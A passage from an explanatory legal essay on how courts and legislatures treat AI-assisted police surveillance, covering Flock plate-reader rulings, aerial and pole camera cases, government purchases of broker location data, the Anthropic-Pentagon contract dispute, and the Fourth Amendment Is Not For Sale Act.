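3. Software compares the plate with lists of stolen cars and wanted people, and alerts officers if it finds a match. If it finds none, the record stays in the database anyway, normally for 30 days.
4. An officer types in a plate, a description of a car, or a place and time, and gives a reason for the query. The search can cover other agencies' cameras as well as the officer's own.
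5. The system returns the matching photographs. Put in order, they show where the car has been.

AI does the reading in the first step and makes the fourth practical, since nobody could look through that many photographs by hand. It also lets police start without a plate number. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) describes a hypothetical camera that alerts federal agents when it reads a pro-immigration bumper sticker on a protester's car.

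The police case for alerts is that they find stolen cars and wanted people quickly. Alerts do not require a month of records, but investigations often do, because officers may not learn which car they want until days after a crime. Police have used the databases to investigate kidnappings and robberies. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders also cite a study suggesting that the cameras reduce car theft. According to a critique listed by Reason, the study did not show a causal effect. It seems safer to say that the cameras help solve particular crimes than that they reduce crime overall.

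Plate readers also produce bad leads. After a hit-and-run in Florida killed three people in October 2025, investigators used Flock to find a nearby black Dodge Durango registered to Lindsey Isaacs, 23. She spent 13 days in jail, the R Street Institute reports, before a second team noticed that her car was undamaged. Authorities in Georgia have arrested at least 20 officials for misusing the technology, with some help from Flock's logs of who searched for what.

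### Planes and pole cameras

The strongest precedent for limiting surveillance in public comes from Baltimore. For six months in 2020, a contractor flew planes over the city for the police for up to about twelve hours a day, weather permitting. Their cameras photographed 32 square miles every second, covering roughly 90 per cent of the city, and each person appeared as a single dot. The contractor kept the images for 45 days, and its analysts used them to follow people and cars to and from crime scenes.

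In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit ruled, eight to seven, that police conducted a search when they accessed the city's aerial surveillance data. Chief Judge Roger Gregory reasoned that analysts could work out who a dot in the aerial photographs was from where it started and ended its day, and could check it against cameras and plate readers on the ground. The gaps at night made little difference, because people mostly sleep at home. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, dissenting, thought the court was taking a limited tool away from a city with a terrible murder rate. The majority's reasoning is important for AI because the photographs identified nobody until someone analysed them. But Gregory held that the search occurred when police accessed the data, so he did not have to decide whether analysis alone could be a search.

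Courts have been more tolerant of cameras fixed on one place. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), agents used three pole cameras to film the outside of an Illinois man's home for nearly eighteen months, and stored the footage to watch later. The Seventh Circuit ruled that this was not a search, since any passer-by could have seen what the cameras recorded. Judge Joel Flaum was uneasy about the result because, if people lose an expectation of privacy whenever a technology becomes common, the government can weaken the Amendment's protection by installing more cameras.

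In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), agents used a pole camera to record the front of a house in Springfield, Massachusetts, for about eight months and kept a digital, searchable copy. The First Circuit's six judges split evenly on whether that was a search, although all six agreed that prosecutors could use the evidence. Plate readers are hard to classify alongside pole cameras, which record everything in one place, or the Baltimore planes, which recorded a little of what happened across the city, because they record a car for only an instant at each of many places.

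### The rulings on plate readers

For years, judges decided license plate reader cases mostly by how many photographs the cameras had taken. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court considered four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod. Police kept the cameras' records for a year. The court found no search, but said that using enough cameras in enough places would be a search. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question" but refused to exclude the evidence. The opinion lists earlier cases involving two images, three locations, about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks, and 106 results over four and a half months.

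A lawsuit in Norfolk, Virginia, challenges the city's whole network of 176 Flock cameras, which are grouped in 75 clusters. Virginia law now requires police to delete most readings after 21 days. Judge Mark Davis initially let the case proceed, writing that a reasonable person could think the system violated society's expectations of privacy, but he ruled for the city in January 2026. He found that the network was not extensive enough to track people comprehensively, according to Ban the Cams' *Judge dismisses case alleging use of Flock cameras in Virginia city* (2026). In GlobeNewswire's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026), Flock's chief legal officer said that more than 30 courts had reached the same conclusion about fixed plate readers.

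*Chatrie* came five months later. According to Kerr's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Reason, 2026), the first ruling on Flock after *Chatrie* was *United States v. Riley*. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the cameras of Culver City and Carson, California, and got four photographs of the defendant's car from each. In September, Judge Virginia Phillips held that this was not a search. She reasoned that the photographs did not let police reconstruct the defendant's complete routes and revealed nothing about his family, politics or religion.

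On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill of Oklahoma decided *United States v. Kyle* the other way. Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County deputy, had started following Melisa Kyle's rental car only because it had California plates. He searched Flock's national database and gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) points out that he had not yet seen a violation. The search returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. Alaniz stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine in the car.

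Hill excluded the drugs. She accepted that Flock tracks people less closely than a phone does, but objected that police could "indiscriminately and passively catalog your whereabouts over an extended period of time". In *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*, Smalley (2026) quotes Ferguson as saying that Hill was the first judge to require a warrant for some plate-reader searches. The case also illustrates what Ferguson warned about in 2017, since most of the deputy's suspicion came from the database.

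Most other judges have not followed Hill. The next day, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network under the state constitution, a result Reason considers much more typical. In late November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama refused to exclude Flock evidence in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis viewed a reading as only a "snapshot" of a car on a public road, and he thought a judge "must rule on the facts as they are" instead of guessing what Flock might become. Two weeks earlier, Tokson had written that recent cases indicated the cameras were unconstitutional. That is a reasonable argument from *Chatrie*, but it does not yet accurately describe how courts usually rule.

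### What Chatrie does for drivers

*Chatrie* undermines the habit of counting the photographs police obtained, because Kagan considered the record police could reach rather than how much they took from it. An officer who queries a month of plate readings does not know whether the search will return four photographs or fifty. If Kagan's reasoning applies, Phillips should have given little weight to the eight photographs and asked what the database could have revealed. She partly addressed that question when she found no sign that police could have recreated the defendant's whole routes.

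The comparison with phones helps challengers less. Google's Location History collected as many points in 100 minutes as Flock collected on Kyle in a month, and it followed phones indoors, which was one of Kagan's grounds for setting *Knotts* aside. Hill replied that phones "also move in public places". They do, but the Court was protecting a record that covered movement both indoors and in public, while a plate reader records only vehicles on the road.

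Challengers have a better answer when cameras show where people park. Kagan's examples included visits to a psychiatrist and an abortion clinic, and a camera at the entrance to a clinic's car park can reveal such a visit about as well as a phone can. In May 2025, Texas officers used a single query to search 83,000 cameras, some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff told reporters that her family feared she would bleed to death. Cameras near homes raise a similar problem. In Greers Ferry, Arkansas, a couple complained that a Flock camera across the road photographed their yard and recorded each time they left and returned, and the town later agreed to remove it. Under *Knotts*, though, the government can reply that a neighbour could have seen the same things.

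For that reason, the Baltimore decision may help drivers more than *Chatrie* does. The Fourth Circuit found a search even though the planes never saw inside a building. The Norfolk plaintiffs have appealed to the same court, which must now decide whether 75 clusters of cameras are more like the planes or a few officers standing at junctions. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) notes that the court will have guidance from *Chatrie* that Davis did not have.

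One drawback of a test based on the size of the network is that a query that is legal today could become a search after the city installs another hundred cameras, and the officer making it might not know. Lewis's answer, to judge only today's system, is also hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*, which requires courts to consider "more sophisticated systems that are already in use or in development". Kerr, who dislikes tests that depend on quantity, expects *Chatrie* to make courts rethink plate readers. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind Lewis, heard argument on the question on 29 July.

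## Data the government buys, and the bill to require warrants

Police need a network of cameras to follow cars, but an agency can follow phones by buying records that the advertising industry already collects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the agency needs a warrant to buy them, and since 2021 Congress has been considering a bill that would require one.

### From a weather app to an agency

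Tokson (2023), in *When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data*, describes how the Weather Channel's app asked users for access to their location. The prompt promised "personalized local weather data, alerts, and forecasts" but did not mention that the company would sell users' locations. The company disclosed the sales in a separate privacy policy, which most people never read.

A phone app can pass on the phone's location and the time, along with an advertising identifier, a number used in place of the owner's name. A data broker collects such records from many apps and combines them. The parent company of one broker, Venntel, claims to have location data from more than 150 million devices. Agencies usually pay for access to software that searches the records. An officer enters a device's identifier or selects an area on a map, and the software shows where the phones have been. The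 records carry no names, but some vendors help police work out whose phone it is.

The agency can then combine her record with others. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool from Palantir to link government and commercial databases. Older tools of this kind mostly match records that share a detail, such as a phone number. With a language model, an analyst could also ask who is likely to join a protest against ICE.

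### What agencies have bought

ICE began buying access to Venntel's data in 2018. Its officers noticed phones crossing a closed stretch of the Mexican border in a straight line, and concluded that they were passing through a tunnel that ended in a disused KFC restaurant in San Luis, Arizona. ICE told the local police, who stopped the restaurant owner's car and found drugs. The police gave an "equipment violation" as the reason for the stop and kept the phone tracking out of their records. Some vendors' contracts forbid agencies to mention the vendors' products in court, which helps explain why judges have said so little about them.

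That same year, the Missouri State Highway Patrol began using a service called Fog Reveal (Tokson, 2024, *Government Purchases of Private Data*). While investigating the murder of a snake breeder, officers picked out a phone that had been at his home and traced a month of its movements. The phone belonged to the family's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the killing.

The military buys data on a larger scale. Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged receiving phone locations from inside the United States. According to Just Security, several military branches have reportedly paid for a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

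Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance since the start of 2025, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*. The total includes a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters people-search database, and real-time phone tracking through brokers such as Pen-Link. These products raise different legal issues because a live location reveals much more than an old address. In a 2026 speech to Congress, a senator said the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly used purchased data to track protesters in real time.

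The public still knows little about how much data the government buys or how much it spends on it. Intelligence agencies published their first report on commercial data in September 2026, with some figures on their spending and on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, criticizes federal police agencies for disclosing less.

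### The case that buying is not a search

In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought magazines from an adult bookshop. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the shop offered its goods to the public and sold them willingly. Government lawyers apply the same reasoning to purchases from data brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has said it does not read *Carpenter* "to require a judicial warrant endorsing purchase or use of commercially available data". On this reading, *Carpenter* limits what the government can force a phone company to hand over, and a broker who sells data has not been forced. In *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (2021), Kerr also defended the legality of purchases, at least under the circumstances of the time.

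Sobel's *End-Running Warrants* adds an argument based on the rule that the Amendment restrains only the government, not private parties. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package and called in a federal agent, who looked through it again. The Court held that the agent's inspection was not a search as long as it revealed nothing the employees had not already found. Sobel views a purchase the same way, because the broker has already examined the data and chooses to hand it over. He also argues that an agency buying in an ordinary market coerces nobody, so the purchase is not "state action", the kind of government conduct the Constitution regulates.

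Sobel regrets this conclusion. He thinks people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the location records that brokers sell, and that neither an app's terms of service nor the broker's consent removes it.

His argument about markets seems the weaker of the two. Some of the cases he cites were about whether bodies such as the US Olympic Committee count as part of the government, and nobody doubts that the FBI does. The buyer in *Macon* was a detective, and the Court considered whether he had conducted a search, not whether he was acting for the state. Even Kerr called it "unclear how the state action doctrine applies to sales of records".

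*Jacobsen* helps the government more, but only if the agency learns no more than the broker did. A broker may know only that a numbered device spends its nights at a certain address. An agency that works out the owner's name, job and religion has learned more than that. Sobel replies that *Jacobsen* allowed for agents who already know more about a suspect than the private searcher does. That is a good answer when an agent happens to remember something about one suspect. Unless one accepts the acquisition view, it is less convincing when an AI system compares every device in a purchased file with every other database the agency holds.

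### What brokers really offer the public

Tokson disputes the comparison with a shop. Companies such as Fog Reveal's maker sell their tracking services only to law enforcement, for thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Advertisers can buy location data, but in large blocks without names, which are of little use for following one person. An ordinary person cannot buy a record of a neighbour's movements from either kind of seller.

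Tokson argues that the government might still need a warrant even if anyone could buy the data. In *Kyllo*, the police needed a warrant to use an infrared camera, although anybody could buy or rent such a camera. The Court asked whether the device was in "general public use", and few people routinely look up data from a stranger's phone.

Tokson also relies on the principle, which courts apply to other parts of the Constitution, that officials may not do indirectly what they may not do directly. Police could not, for example, avoid *Kyllo* by paying a contractor to take the infrared pictures. Dori Rahbar reaches the same conclusion in *Laundering Data* (2022), arguing that a purchase is a search because people keep their expectation of privacy in the records no matter who holds them.

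The only ruling Tokson cites on the point is *Cooper v. Hutcheson*, in which a Missouri sheriff used a phone-tracking service from Securus. A federal district court let a claim against him go ahead, reasoning that a firm that served only law enforcement and willingly took part in the tracking could count as part of the government. The case offers only modest support because the court assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true. It also would not obviously cover a broker that sells mainly to advertisers.

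Two facts count against Tokson. In the months before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the broker SafeGraph sold week-long sets of data about visitors to Planned Parenthood clinics, including where they had come from, so some sensitive information is available to buyers well beyond the police. Tokson also suggests that agencies turned to brokers because of *Carpenter*, since several started buying in the summer of 2018, just after the ruling. But Sobel dates Homeland Security's first purchases to 2017, before the ruling. The evasion argument can hold even if agencies had no bad motive, but the timing is weaker evidence of one than Tokson implies.

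### Purchases after Chatrie

*Chatrie* leaves the government with fewer arguments for buying location data without a warrant. Officials at the Internal Revenue Service had reasoned that app users disclose their locations voluntarily and so lose Fourth Amendment protection. Kagan rejected that argument even for people who had switched on Location History, and the woman with the weather app agreed to much less. An agency also can't defend a purchase by saying it looked at only an hour or two of data.

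But Google had handed over Chatrie's data in response to a warrant, and older cases support both sides when people help the police by choice. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let police into a guest's room, and the Court held that the clerk could not give up the guest's rights. Paying the clerk would not have changed that. But a chambermaid who had seen a gun in the room could have told the police about it, whether or not they paid her.

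A broker, like the maid, already has the information, but giving officers software that lets them look up any phone at any time is closer to handing them the keys. Kagan's concern in *Chatrie* was the complete record that police could reach, and the software gives them access to such a record. Tokson's argument is therefore strong for phone-tracking services, and weaker for address histories or counts of visitors to a building. Agencies have not accepted it even for phone tracking. Three weeks after *Chatrie*, Just Security reported that they still read the warrant requirement as applying only to records they compel others to hand over.

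### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026, the legality of government data purchases became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic's Claude model was running on the department's classified networks under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to replace those terms with "any lawful use". In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive objected that the law permits too much. For example, he wrote, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

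That statement confirms that bought data was one of Anthropic's reasons. The evidence that the issue ended the talks is less direct. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a *New York Times* report that the department specifically wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as locations and web browsing. A court exhibit quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6* shows that the two sides were still bargaining over a "bulk collection section" on 4 March. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" and asked for one more change, from "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with". The email does not mention purchases, but the change would matter for them, because an agency can act in accordance with the law when no law forbids what it does, even if none expressly permits it.

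The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful, writing that national security was no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). MeriTalk reported that a separate case in Washington was still pending. Neither the designation nor the ruling settled whether the purchases are legal.

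OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department and then added to it. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the new language forbids domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired data, and that the deal does not cover intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. The clause, which Axios printed in *Scoop* (2026), applies to "deliberate" tracking and to systems "intentionally used" for surveillance. The department could argue that neither word fits a model that profiles Americans while looking for foreigners. An OpenAI official also said publicly that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept (2026) called this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the department's purchases.

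Outsiders can't easily judge how likely the department is to use AI in this way. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) notes that most publicly reported surveillance has involved the National Security Agency and Homeland Security, not the wider Pentagon. But in May the department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks, so the limits on how it uses those systems depend largely on what Congress makes unlawful.

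### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

Twenty senators, led by Ron Wyden of Oregon, introduced the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2021. As they wrote it, the bill had five main parts:

1. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies could not obtain covered records from a third party "in exchange for anything of value". This would bind state and local police as well as federal agencies.
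2. Covered records would include location information and the contents of communications, if they came from a person's account or device. The ban would also extend to data that someone had obtained by hacking, deception or breaking a privacy policy. It would protect people in the United States and Americans abroad.
3. An agency that wanted such records from a broker would need a court order.
4. Existing privacy rules for phone and internet companies would also apply to firms that own cables and cell towers.
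5. Agencies could no longer acquire records of Americans' international calls and messages without going through the foreign intelligence court, and the attorney general would lose the power to grant immunity to companies that assist with surveillance outside the statutes.

The bill does not cover private buyers or data about foreigners abroad. It would probably not cover most plate-reader records either, because Flock's cameras collect them from the roadside rather than from anyone's account or device. The bill regulates how agencies get data, so it would not limit what an AI system does with records they obtain lawfully.

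The House passed a version of the bill on 17 April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with support from both parties. The warrant requirement for purchased data proved slightly more popular than one for searching Americans' messages collected under Section 702, on which the House had split 212 to 212 five days earlier. Supporters argued that agencies were buying data to avoid the Constitution. The Biden administration opposed the bill, saying American investigators would lose information that companies and foreign governments could still buy.

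Sobel makes the same criticism and would prefer a general privacy law that restricts sales to everyone. Congress partly met the objection a week after the vote, when it barred brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea or to companies they control. In any case, the objection is a reason to restrict other buyers as well as the government. A foreign government may be able to blackmail an American with location data, but it cannot arrest people in the United States, as the American government can.

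The Senate never took up the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. In 2026 its supporters attached it to the renewal of Section 702, which the intelligence agencies badly want. The Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* would extend Section 702 for four years and includes the earlier bill as its second title. The rival SAFE Act would also end warrantless purchases of data from brokers.

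Congress extended Section 702 twice in April, for ten days and then for 45, while members argued over privacy, according to The Washington Times (2026). A third extension failed, and the law lapsed on 12 June. A court had already approved the programme's procedures for a year, which reduced the pressure the lapse put on the agencies. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

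In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the new Congress arrives, while Wyden opposed any renewal without major reforms. One option was to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, but this was still undecided on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress renews the law without changes, supporters of the purchase ban will lose their best chance to get the ban through the Senate.

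### Montana, and who should make the rules

Montana's Senate Bill 282, which took effect in October 2025, bars state and local agencies from buying several kinds of personal data, including precise location, the contents of communications and information about health or religion. Police can still get the data with a warrant, an investigative subpoena approved by a court, or the person's consent. The law covers more kinds of information than the 2021 federal bill, but it cannot bind ICE, the FBI or the military.

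Alito suggested in *Jones* that legislatures are better placed than courts to set rules for new technology, because they can gauge public opinion and draw detailed lines. This applies well to data purchases, since a legislature can list the kinds of data that need a warrant, provide for emergencies and make agencies report what they buy. A judge has to wait for a defendant who knows about the purchase, and the sellers' secrecy clauses make such defendants rare. Tokson thinks the Amendment already forbids many purchases, but he accepts that this secrecy may make legislation necessary.

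Congress has not passed the bill after more than five years, and agencies have largely written their own rules, which is a reason not to rely on legislatures alone. Under a 2024 framework, intelligence agencies are supposed to give extra protection to "sensitive" commercial data, but the framework does not list location tracking as sensitive, according to Just Security. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of information about Americans. A court ruling that buying phone location data is a search would set a minimum standard that agencies could not avoid through their own definitions, and Congress could still add rules on reporting, storage and analysis.
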